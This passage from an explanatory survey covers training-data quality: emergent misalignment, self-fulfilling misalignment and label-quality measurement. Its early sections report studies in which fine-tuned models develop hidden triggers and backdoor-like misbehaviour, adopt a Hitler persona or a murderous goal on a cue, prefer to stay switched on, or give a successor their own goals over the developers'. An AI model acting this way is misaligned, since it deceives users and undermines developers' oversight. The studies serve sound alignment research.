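Misaligned models can misbehave in different ways, which is evidence against the idea that fine-tuning selects a single evil persona. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy, in eight open models fine-tuned on 13 datasets. Models with nearly the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had changed. Wang and colleagues had also found that their insecure-code models more often expressed a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful recommendations.

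*We need a better way to evaluate emergent misalignment* found only traces of the effect, and only on some types of question. It took this inconsistency as evidence against a single evil persona. A mixture of several characters, each brought out by different questions, would explain it better.

The unevenness is partly predictable. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could predict how badly a fine-tuned model would answer a question by looking at the original model's internal activity as it read the question. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) compared how often five models showed a trained persona on the subject they were trained on and on other subjects. After a standard rescaling of the percentages, the results for all five models fell along roughly the same line.

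Domingues and colleagues point out that many studies use about 50 questions or fewer, sometimes fewer than ten, and that changing the judge or the threshold can shift the rate substantially even when the answers are identical. Rates of 20% in one study and 40% in another may therefore not reflect any difference between the models.

### Harmless facts with broad effects

Training data can change a model's behaviour broadly without containing any bad behaviour. Bruce Schneier's *Corrupting LLMs Through Weird Generalizations* (2026) quotes a summary of later experiments by Betley's group. The group fine-tuned a model to use obsolete 19th-century names when answering questions about birds. On other subjects, the model then behaved as if it were in that century, citing the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

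In another experiment, the group wrote 90 questions and answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as a fondness for Wagner. Each answer was harmless and none identified Hitler on its own, but a combination of such facts can single a person out. If each fact were independent and true of half of all people, 20 of them would fit only about one person in a million. The 90 examples shared an unusual answer format and were mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. When Dubiński and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4.1 and asked for the same format, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time, and 11% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned. Without the format, it behaved normally.

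A third model learned the benevolent goals of the Terminator in the second film. When told that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, it adopted the murderous goals of that film's Terminator. Its fine-tuning data contained neither the date nor the murderous goals, so the model must have learned the connection between them in pretraining.

A filter that checks examples one at a time would find nothing to remove from any of these datasets. It would have to assess what the examples together imply about their author, which depends on what the model has already learned. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Homeopathic Learning* that auditing part of a training set in isolation can also miss harm that appears only in the full mixture. They found that the archaic bird names had little effect by themselves on two small open models. But when they marked those examples with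 a cue and added modern bird names without it, the 19th-century persona became common whenever the cue appeared. The models apparently learned from the contrast that the cue mattered.

### Simplicity and the effect of ordinary data

A model could fit 6,000 insecure programs by becoming malicious in general, or by learning only to write insecure code. Both solutions fit the data, so the outcome depends on which one training favours. *You Are What You Eat*, a position paper by Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), argues that this problem affects all attempts to align AI through data. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and a simplified version of human values may be easier to learn than the values themselves.

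For an idealised Bayesian learner, they compare a simple solution with a more accurate but more complex one. After n examples, and leaving out smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds in favour of the simple one is

k ln n − g n

where k is the difference in complexity and g is the extra loss per example of the simple solution. If k is 50 and g is 0.001 nats, the learner prefers the simple solution until it has seen about 670,000 examples. With enough data it switches to the accurate one. Ordinary training is not exactly Bayesian, but Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small networks also approached a simpler solution first.

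If g is zero, the model learns the simpler solution however much data there is. Training on insecure code alone may be such a case, provided that general malice is simpler for a model to represent than a habit confined to programming. Adding ordinary helpful answers would make g positive, because a generally malicious character predicts them badly. But a character that is malicious only when working with code would still fit all the data.

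Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On standard questions, misaligned answers stayed below 0.4% even when 90% of the data was insecure code. When asked to format its answer as a Python string, the model gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time after training on 20% insecure code and 25.0% after training on 90%. In another test, 20% of the training data was recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest was safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

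These results partly answer the objection that narrow fine-tuning is unrealistic because real training data is always mixed. Mixing does greatly weaken the effect. Wang and colleagues needed 75% insecure code, or 25% wrong health advice, before their standard test showed even mild misalignment, though the toxic persona feature became more active at 5%. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that when ordinary chat made up half the data, only one of six fine-tuned models was significantly misaligned, at 18%. The remaining risk is bad behaviour limited to contexts that the ordinary data doesn't cover, much like the backdoors that a few hundred poisoned documents can create.

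Good data can also reverse the change. Wang and colleagues restored GPT-4o with about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked almost as well. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found similarly quick recoveries but traced most of them to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. When the lengths matched, models could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. After 10,000 ordinary examples, Dubiński and colleagues' GPT-4o model still misbehaved more often under the Python instruction, but in only 0.41% of answers.

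### Does writing about dangerous AI make AI dangerous?

If models learn characters from pretraining text, they may also learn from it how an AI is supposed to behave. In *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025), Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, argued that training a powerful model to predict essays about AIs with bad goals makes it more likely to adopt such goals. One piece of evidence came from influence functions, which estimate how much each training text contributed to an output. When a model answered that it preferred to stay switched on, the text ranked most influential was a script about HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

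A commenter replied that the second-ranked text was about a man dying of thirst who faces a snake. A model can evidently learn about self-preservation from stories about people. Others objected that a sufficiently capable AI would figure out on its own that deception is possible. Turner answered that the hypothesis is about how a model tends to act, regardless of what it knows. Turner added that the remedy should be to change how AIs are trained, and that pessimists should not stop sharing their views.

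In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested the idea by comparing four versions of a 6.9-billion-parameter language model, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. One version learned from unfiltered web text, and another from the same text without the documents that mentioned AI, about 9% of the total. The other two learned from the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the tokens, which showed AIs behaving badly in one version and well in the other when the stakes were high.

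They then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it scenarios with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model was designing its successor and could give it either the developers' goals or its own. The synthetic documents covered the scenarios that came from articles but not those from textbooks. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action.

| Pretraining data | Article scenarios | Textbook scenarios |
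|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Examples of bad AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Examples of good AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked far better than removing text about AI, and the benefit extended to scenarios the documents did not cover. Tice and colleagues note that many of the good examples describe an AI that considers the harmful option and rejects it. Filtered training text contains almost no such situations.

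The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. Each question appeared with its answers in both orders, so guessing would give 50%, and scores of 45% and 51% show little preference either way. Adding bad examples made no difference on the textbook scenarios. Filtering had a clearer effect, but it removed neutral and favourable discussion of AI as well as pessimistic discussion, so it's unclear which removal was responsible.

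All four models then went through the same post-training, on 2.15 million conversations and 270,000 comparisons of answers. With an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model that had seen extra good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Without the instruction, its rate was 13%, slightly higher than before post-training. The model that had seen extra bad examples ended up better than the unfiltered one, the opposite of what Turner's hypothesis predicts. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. However, bad examples inserted only near the end of pretraining did leave a lasting increase in misaligned choices.

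Good examples also worked when added only in the last 1% of pretraining, giving a rate of 15% after post-training, so a developer could apply the method to an existing model. The method lowered average performance on general benchmarks by 2–4 percentage points. Tice and colleagues could run each version only once, and their models were too small to test on anything more realistic than two-option questions. They also found that the good examples did not protect a model against emergent misalignment from later narrow fine-tuning.

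## How is data quality measured?

Developers can check how often annotators agree, how often a trained model's predictions differ from the labels, and how closely a web page resembles trusted text. These checks find random errors fairly well. They tend to miss mistakes that annotators share or that a model has learned to copy, and they often flag examples that are merely unusual.

### Agreement between annotators

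The simplest check is to give two people the same examples and count how often their labels match. Some labels will match by chance, especially if one answer is much more common than the others. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed share of matching labels, and p_e is the share expected if the annotators labelled at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

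Suppose two annotators answer "yes" or "no" to 100 questions and agree on 80. If each says "yes" half the time, the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If each says "yes" 90% of the time, p_e is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and kappa is −0.02/0.18, or about −0.11.

| Each annotator's "yes" rate | Both "yes" | Both "no" | Different answers | Kappa |
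|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 40 | 40 | 20 | 0.60 |
| 90% | 80 | 0 | 20 | −0.11 |

Two annotators might each answer "yes" to 90 of 100 questions and "no" to the other ten, but never say "no" to the same question. If the "no" cases are the ones that matter, such as rare tumours, these labels don't help find them. But if every true answer was "yes", each annotator was right 90% of the time.

*Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* describes a real case in which two examiners judged from 60 eyes whether animals were suitable for breeding. They agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because both examiners said "yes" for 52 of those 53. Kappa would have been 0.77 if the same number of agreements had been split almost evenly between "yes" and "no".

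Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha can measure agreement among more than two annotators. According to *Measuring agreement among several raters*, all measures of this type can give a low value despite high agreement. A popular scale calls kappas of 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but its inventors based it on their own opinion. A table of counts is more informative than any of these single numbers.

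### What agreement leaves out

In *The Benefits of a Model of Annotation*, Passonneau and Carpenter (2014) point out that two annotators who make the same mistake count as agreeing. If both are 80% accurate on yes/no questions and err independently, they match on 68% of them, including 4% where both are wrong. If they always make the same mistakes, they match on every question but are still 80% accurate. Two annotators who got every yes/no question wrong would have a perfect kappa, as long as both answers occurred. In one project to label names in text, annotators tended to miss the same hard-to-spot names, which raised their agreement on wrong labels.

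Low agreement between annotators doesn't always mean poor work. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe et al., 2026) reviews evidence that people who tend to put themselves down rate more messages as harmful than others do. Annotators can also disagree because they lack context. "Sorry, I cannot do it for you" can be neutral or hostile depending on the tone of voice, which a transcript leaves out.

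If 60 of 100 annotators call a message harmful and 40 don't, their answers have an entropy of 0.97 bits. Keeping only the majority label discards this disagreement. Asking the same annotators twice helps to show whether they really disagree or whether individuals answer inconsistently.

### Estimating reliability without an answer key

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) showed how to estimate each annotator's error rates when nobody knows the true answers. They developed the method for patient records.

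A simplified case shows why this is possible. Three annotators answer yes/no questions with accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃, and their errors are independent. Annotators 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate, A₁₂, satisfies

2A₁₂ − 1 = (2a₁ − 1)(2a₂ − 1)

Each pair gives one such equation, and three equations are enough to find three accuracies. Suppose annotators 1 and 2 agree on 74% of questions, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. The left-hand sides are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the first two and dividing by the third gives (2a₁ − 1)² = 0.64, so annotator 1 is 90% accurate. Annotators 2 and 3 are 80% and 70% accurate, respectively.

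The square root could also be negative, in which case the accuracies would be 10%, 20% and 30%. The agreement rates fit both solutions equally well, so we have to assume that the annotators are usually right.

Dawid and Skene's full model gives each annotator a separate set of error rates for each true category. The usual procedure takes the majority votes as provisional answers and estimates each annotator's error rates from them. It then uses those rates to recalculate how probable each answer is, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change.

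The result can overturn a majority vote. In an example from Passonneau and Carpenter, 20% of true answers are "yes". Two annotators say "yes" to an item and a third says "no".

| Annotator | Says "yes" when the truth is "yes" | Says "yes" when the truth is "no" | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 40% | Yes |
| 2 | 65% | 30% | Yes |
| 3 | 90% | 20% | No |

The relative weight of "yes" is 0.2 × 0.75 × 0.65 × 0.1 = 0.00975, and that of "no" is 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.0768. The probability of "yes" is therefore only 11%. The third annotator rarely misses a "yes", while the other two often say "yes" by mistake.

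Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic (2023), in *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings*, applied a version of the model to ratings by five anaesthetists of the health of 45 patients before surgery. It assigned 40 of the patients to a category with near certainty. Pullin and colleagues warn that the traditional way of fitting the model often produces implausible error rates of exactly 0 or 1, and they recommend a method that better preserves the uncertainty.

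In another example, five dentists looked for tooth decay in X-rays. All five called 1,880 of the teeth healthy, and the fifth dentist alone saw decay in another 789. By the model's estimate, this dentist was much better at recognising decay than at recognising healthy teeth. But if some decay doesn't show up on X-rays, all five would miss it, and comparing their answers couldn't reveal that. The calculation relies on errors being independent, so shared errors can make its results wrong.

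### Confident learning

Most large datasets have only one label per example, so there is no second annotator's label to compare it with. *Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) instead compares each label with a model's prediction.

A developer might have 1,000 photographs, 600 labelled "husky" and 400 labelled "wolf". The developer divides them into four parts and trains a model on three parts at a time to predict the labels in the fourth. Each photograph then has a prediction from a model that was not trained on its label. This matters because a network can memorise wrong labels in its training data and would then repeat them in its predictions.

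The developer next calculates a threshold for each class. The husky threshold is the average probability of "husky" among photographs with that label, say 0.80. The wolf threshold, calculated the same way, might be 0.60. A photograph with a wolf probability of 0.60 or more counts as a likely wolf, whatever its label. One that reaches neither threshold isn't counted. (With more classes, a photograph may reach several thresholds, and it is then assigned to the most probable of those classes.) Separate thresholds compensate for a model that is generally more confident about one class.

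The counts might look like this:

| Label | Likely husky | Likely wolf | Not counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 400 | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| Wolf | 20 | 180 | 200 | 400 |

The developer scales each row up to its total to allow for the uncounted photographs. The husky row becomes 480 and 120, and the wolf row becomes 40 and 360. The estimate is therefore 120 + 40 = 160 wrong labels, or 16%. The developer can then inspect the 120 photographs labelled "husky" with the lowest husky probability and the 40 labelled "wolf" with the lowest wolf probability.

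Northcutt and colleagues prove that the counts identify every wrong label and no correct ones under certain conditions, mainly that the chance of an error depends only on the true class, that the correct label is the most common one in every class, and that the model's probabilities aren't too inaccurate. Chen and colleagues found that real errors often violate the first condition.

For example, annotators labelled 70% of the photographs of huskies in snow "wolf", so a well-fitted model gives each one a wolf probability of about 0.7. This is above the wolf threshold of 0.60, so the method accepts the wrong "wolf" labels and flags the correct "husky" labels as errors. Deleting the flagged photographs would make the bias worse.

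### Error rates in well-known test sets

Errors in test data distort the scores that developers use to choose between models. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) used confident learning to flag possible label errors in ten popular datasets. Five crowd workers then examined each flagged example, or each example in a random sample if too many were flagged. An example counted as an error if fewer than three of the five accepted its original label.

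| Dataset | Flagged examples checked | Confirmed errors | Estimated error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| AudioSet (sound clips) | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| ImageNet (photographs) | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
| QuickDraw (sketches) | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |

The average across all ten was 3.3%. This is a minimum, because nobody checked the examples the method did not flag. The workers confirmed only 51% of the flagged examples on average, and 20% for CIFAR-10. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also found that the errors confident learning flagged in CIFAR-10 did not match those that people recognised. False alarms included a close-up of part of a sewing machine and a view of a runway from inside an aeroplane, both unusual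 pictures with correct labels.

Not all confirmed errors were plain mistakes. Of the 2,916 in ImageNet, workers agreed on the model's suggested label for 1,428. They thought both the original and suggested labels applied to 597 and neither applied to 293, and they reached no majority on the rest.

Correcting the test sets did not change the overall ranking of models on ImageNet or CIFAR-10. But on the mislabelled examples alone, larger models matched the original wrong labels more often than smaller models did, and the corrected labels less often. Northcutt and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at learning systematic labelling errors. If the share of mislabelled examples in the ImageNet test set had been six percentage points higher, the small ResNet-18 would have beaten the larger ResNet-50 on corrected labels.

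Benchmarks for language models have similar faults. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam. They estimated that 6.5% of the exam's questions contained an error, a far lower rate than in BIRD's database questions. If 6% of the answers in a key are wrong, a model that is always right scores 94%. A model that scores 97% must be reproducing some of the key's mistakes, perhaps because it saw the key in training.

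Human screening doesn't guarantee a sound benchmark. Software developers checked the real programming problems in SWE-bench Verified before its release. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI said in February 2026 that the benchmark had lost its value. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. Prior exposure raises scores and faulty tests lower them, so the combined error is hard to estimate from a score alone.

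### Measuring text that has no labels

Pretraining text has no separate labels to check, and there is too much of it for people to read. Developers therefore rely on automatic scores as proxies for quality.

One measure of data quality is perplexity, which reflects a model's uncertainty about the next token. A developer can score web pages with a small model trained on trusted text, such as an encyclopedia, and drop the pages with the highest perplexity. This removes garbled text, but also poetry, dialect and specialist writing that are rare in the small model's training text. Repetitive spam is easy to predict and may pass. False statements barely affect the score. If a 500-token page contains a wrong date to which the model assigns one-tenth the probability of the right one, the error adds log₂(10)/500, or about 0.007 bits per token.

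Many developers train a classifier to distinguish trusted text from ordinary web pages, then keep the pages that most resemble the trusted text. Others have a language model rate a sample of pages for educational value and train a smaller classifier to predict its ratings. Both methods can measure style instead of quality. A polished article full of medical misinformation may score well, and such filters disproportionately remove text in African American English.

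Duplicate detection looks for pages that appear many times. Exact copies are easy to find. For near-copies, developers break each page into short overlapping runs of words and calculate s, the number of runs two pages share divided by the number that appear in either. Comparing billions of pages with one another would take too long, so they use a shortcut called MinHash. A random function assigns a number to every run, and developers record the smallest number for each page. Two pages have the same smallest number with probability s.

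A developer might repeat this with 100 functions in 20 groups of five, and compare two pages fully only if all five numbers match in at least one group. The probability of that is

1 − (1 − s⁵)²⁰

which is over 99.9% for pages with an overlap of 0.8, 47% for an overlap of 0.5 and 5% for an overlap of 0.3. Nearly all close copies are caught, with few wasted comparisons. But repetition isn't always a fault, since people also repeat laws, famous speeches and useful instructions. And if hundreds of sites restate the same wrong date in their own words, the pages overlap too little for the method to connect them.

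Influence estimates ask how much one training example changes a model's performance on a chosen test. The direct way is to train the model again without the example, which is far too expensive to do for every page. A common approximation uses gradients. If a training step on example z moves the parameters by −η g(z), where η is the learning rate and g(z) the gradient of the loss, the loss on a test example t changes by about

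−η g(z) · g(t)

Training on z lowers the loss on t if the two gradients point in similar directions and raises it if they point in opposite directions. For example, gradients of (2, 1) and (1, −3) have a dot product of −1, so with a learning rate of 0.01, the loss on t rises by 0.01.

Measuring how each training example affects a model's test results can help find random errors, since Peng and Jin found that the gradients of correct examples resemble one another and those of corrupted examples don't. But a correct but rare example can look useless or harmful if the test contains nothing like it. And if the test contains mislabelled huskies in snow, training examples with the same mistake will appear helpful. Influence on a particular output doesn't measure quality either. In Turner's example, the text that ranked second, about a man dying of thirst, had nothing wrong with it.

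### Language models as annotators and judges

Language models can now do much of this checking by labelling data or judging other models' answers. They are cheap and can work well. Kath and colleagues describe a project in which three language models labelled 48,330 sentences for media bias by majority vote. Classifiers trained on those labels did about as well as those trained on experts' labels, and better than the three language models.

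But language models also have consistent biases. Another study in the same survey found that, across datasets and prompts, some models fine-tuned to follow instructions labelled too little text as abusive, while models trained with human feedback labelled too much.

A panel of models from different companies may not solve this problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven developers, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The task was natural language inference, as in SNLI, and 100 people had labelled each of the 1,000 items. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the human majority.

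The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the formula that Xin applied to groups of graded answers, nine such judges are worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

independent ones, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than about 2.6. The panel's majority vote was 72.0% accurate, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% for nine independent judges with the same individual error rates. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges would have been wrong in about 0.02% of such cases.

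Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7% here, slightly worse than a simple majority vote, as expected when annotators share their mistakes. Choosing judges from different companies helped little, since the most strongly correlated pair was Claude and Gemini. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) attributes shared errors to overlapping training data, similar architectures and reused prompts. Asking the judges to reason step by step increased the correlation.

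Some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. Ambiguity can't explain the whole result, though, because the nine judges were also equivalent to only about two independent judges on a benchmark of paired answers with definite solutions. They were much more accurate on that benchmark, where the panel scored 92.7% and the best judge scored 95.5%.

Random noise in the text can also push a judge's errors in one direction. Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, used 3,822 model-written answers to questions that invite a stereotype. For example, two employees work a double shift, one is exhausted by noon, and the question is who lacked stamina. A judge had to decide whether the answer favoured one person, the other or neither. They then added typing errors to about 30% of the words and asked the judge again.

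| Judge | Changed from neutral to favouring someone | Changed from favouring someone to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Llama judged that about 45% of answers favoured someone without typing errors and 51% with them, although the errors didn't change the meaning. Ryu and colleagues suggest that a judge must understand the whole answer to call it neutral, but that one legible fragment can be enough to suggest a preference. The effect was small in the two stronger judges, and for GPT-5.4 the difference between the two directions could easily be chance.

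The experiment measured only whether verdicts changed. It did not check whether they were right, or whether the person a judge picked was the target of the stereotype. It still suggests a risk in using a weak judge to compare groups of writers. If one online forum has more typing errors than another, its posts may appear more biased even when their content is the same.

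## Which remedies work, and against which faults?

Filtering web text and removing duplicates produce a better language model for the same computing power, and extra labels reduce the effect of random mistakes. These remedies do little about an error that appears in most of the data. Correcting such an error requires knowledge from outside the data, such as an expert's answers or a better choice of what to predict.

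### From web pages to training text

*Olmo 3* (2025), a technical report from the Allen Institute for AI, shows how much of the web a modern pipeline discards. The developers started with 252.6 billion pages from Common Crawl and extracted the readable text from each page's code. They then used rules to remove spam and adult sites, very short or very long pages, pages full of symbols or repeated lines, and pages in languages other than English. Most of what remained was duplicate text.

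| Stage | Pages left (billions) |
|---|---|
| Original pages | 252.6 |
| After rules and language filter | 38.8 |
| After removing exact copies | 12.8 |
| After removing near-copies | 9.8 |
| After cutting passages that recur across pages | 9.7 |
| Final training mix | 3.15 |

Two classifiers sorted the 9.7 billion pages into 24 topics and ranked them by quality within each topic. The developers favoured the higher-ranked pages and used about one in 80 of the pages they started with. These supplied 76% of the 5.9 trillion training tokens, academic PDFs 14% and program code 7%. The developers chose the proportions by training many tiny models on different mixtures and fitting formulas that predicted how well other mixtures would do.

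Two projects tested such steps one at a time. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, trained over 70 models, and Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, ran 416 experiments. Both kept the model and training method fixed while changing the data.

Text extraction mattered a lot. Common Crawl's own plain-text version of each page keeps many menus and standard notices. When Li and colleagues used a stricter extractor instead, their models' average score on 22 tasks rose from 20.7 to 24.5, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect.

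Rules about punctuation also help. One rule from an older dataset drops every line without a closing punctuation mark. It gave the largest gain of any single rule that Penedo and colleagues took from that dataset, but it removed about 30% of the text. They replaced it with three milder rules, one of which drops a page if 12% or fewer of its lines end in punctuation. Together, the three rules removed 22% of the text and worked better.

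### How removing duplicates can backfire

Penedo and colleagues built their dataset, FineWeb, from 96 snapshots of the web. At first they removed near-copies across all the snapshots at once, which left 4 trillion tokens and hardly improved their models. To find out why, they took a snapshot from 2013 that had lost 90% of its text and trained one model on the surviving text and another on the removed text. The removed text produced the better model. The surviving text contained more advertisements and incoherent lists of keywords.

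A likely reason is that useful pages stay online for years, while much spam soon disappears. Suppose one useful page appears in 50 snapshots and 50 different spam pages appear in one snapshot each. Removing duplicates reduces the useful share of the collected pages from half to one in 51.

Removing copies within each snapshot separately left 20 trillion tokens and gave clearly better models. Penedo and colleagues suspect that most of the benefit comes from breaking up huge clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that removing small clusters can do harm. This fits *CuraWeb* (2026), which found that pages generated from the same template substantially reduced performance.

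The developers of Olmo 3 accepted that the number of copies of a page gives some indication of its quality. They removed the copies anyway, so that they could later repeat pages according to a quality score.

### What quality classifiers select

Li and colleagues compared several ways of choosing among pages that had already passed the rules and duplicate removal.

| Pages kept | Average score |
|---|---|
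| All of them | 27.5 |
| Those with the most important incoming links | 26.1 |
| Those that a language model judged helpful | 28.6 |
| Those that a small language model found predictable | 29.0 |
| Those that most resembled chosen reference text | 30.2 |

The best method was a very simple classifier based on words and word pairs, and its results depended heavily on the reference text. In tests with a larger model, the score was 35.7 with Wikipedia as the reference and 41.0 with a mixture of instructions, answers and popular posts from a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Stricter selection also helped, with a score of 41.0 for the top 10% of pages and 38.7 for the top 20%. Benchmarks consist largely of questions, so part of the gain may come from choosing pages that read like answers.

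Penedo and colleagues had Llama 3 rate 460,000 pages for educational value from 0 to 5, then trained a small classifier to predict the ratings. Keeping only pages with a score of at least 3 cut FineWeb from 15 trillion tokens to 1.3 trillion. Models trained on the filtered version scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC, a set of school science questions, compared with 33% and 46% for models trained on the same amount of unfiltered text. More recently, *TBDFiltering* (2026) trained Gemma 3 models on 172 billion tokens and found that filtered text beat a random sample across eight tasks.

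But such a classifier partly measures style. Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, had a language model reword 100,000 web pages in the style of Wikipedia while keeping their information. Three popular classifiers gave the new versions higher scores on average, and between 5% and just over 7% of pages went from rejected to accepted. The fault comes partly from the ratings used to train the classifiers. On 100 pages, chosen mostly because rewording had changed their scores a lot, human raters gave scores 0.77 points lower than a language model did.

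*Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) adds that selection improves benchmark results but does not necessarily make a model better at predicting the reference text. Pages chosen by a classifier can even be better training material than the reference text. According to the paper, this is because the classifier in effect filters the reference text too, so its main use is to remove the worst material. The classifier does not check whether a page is true.

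### Rewriting pages instead of rejecting them

Developers can also have a language model rewrite poor pages as tutorials, tables or questions and answers. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tested this with models of 1.2 billion parameters, each trained on 21 billion tokens. The scores below are averages over 12 benchmarks.

| Source of the pages | Original text only | Half original, half rewritten as tutorials |
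|---|---|---|
| Pages with high educational ratings | 11.82 | 14.30 |
| Pages with low educational ratings | 8.83 | 9.63 |

Rewriting helped good pages three times as much as poor ones. *Synthetic Rewriting as a Quality Multiplier* (2026) also found a larger gain for good sources in Portuguese, where rewriting added 3.4 points with good sources and 0.5 with poor ones. Poor pages can still be useful. When Niklaus and colleagues combined rewritten low-rated pages with original high-rated ones, the score was 12.99, higher than with the high-rated pages alone. *From Data to Device* (2026) found that, in German, a model trained only on rewritten lower-quality pages did about as well as models trained on pages that were better to begin with.

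However, rewriting reduces variety. Of 10,000 maths problems that the model Qwen3 wrote from web pages, 7,619 began in exactly the same way. The model SmolLM2 followed its instructions less well, and only 68% of its problems in one sample had complete solutions, yet models trained on its more varied text performed better. Original text is also still needed. Without it, the score for tutorials fell from 14.30 to 12.32, mostly because of weaker results on everyday language and common sense.

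Larger rewriting models brought little benefit, so the method can use a small model, which takes less compute. But some of the gain may come from text that resembles the benchmarks' format. Rewriting also doesn't correct factual errors such as wrong dates, because a model that follows an instruction to preserve a page's information will preserve its errors too.

### When to show the best data

Good text is scarce, so many developers save it for midtraining, a shorter stage after the main pretraining. They also usually lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which makes the model's updates smallest on its best data. *How Should LLMs Consume High-Quality Data?* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives a better schedule from a simple mathematical model.

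In their model, every label is the true value plus a random error that averages zero. Good data has errors with a small variance and bad data has errors with a large one. After training for a time t, the error beyond the unavoidable minimum is roughly

t^(−s) + η ∫ K(t − τ) σ²(τ)/b(τ) dτ

The first term shrinks as the model learns the pattern, at a speed set by s. The second adds up the noise from each earlier moment τ, where σ² is the variance of the label errors at that moment, b is the number of examples in a batch, and η is the learning rate. K is the share of that noise that remains. In one case, K falls as (elapsed time + 1)^(−1.5), so noise from 100 units of time ago counts about a thousandth as much as noise from the present. With a constant batch size, using the clean data last is therefore best.

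Clean data also allows smaller batches. If its errors have a quarter of the variance, a batch a quarter of the size adds the same noise per step, so the model can take four times as many steps on the same text. Zhu and colleagues therefore recommend reducing the batch size when the clean data begins, keeping it low for a while, then raising it to average out the remaining noise.

In a test on a model with 15 billion parameters and 108 billion tokens of midtraining text, the method averaged 51.5% accuracy over 14 benchmarks, compared with 49.8% and 48.5% for two standard schedules. On public data, it beat the best alternative by 3.3 points for a small model and 5.3 for a larger one. In an earlier test on ordinary pretraining text, where quality did not improve partway through, reducing the batch size did slightly worse than steadily raising it, as the theory predicts. The small batches made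 training take 10–20% longer.

The theory covers only errors that average to zero. If most pages repeat the same myth, the good data has to contradict it, because using larger batches and introducing the good data later will not average the myth out.

### The case against heavy filtering

Strict filters discard some subjects and ways of writing more than others. Penedo and colleagues found that their educational filter favoured history and teaching over business, entertainment and travel. Models trained on the filtered text were also worse at predicting tweets in African American English. *Olmo 3* reduces the bias between subjects by ranking each page only against others on the same topic, but pages written in a particular dialect can still be ranked lower within their topic.

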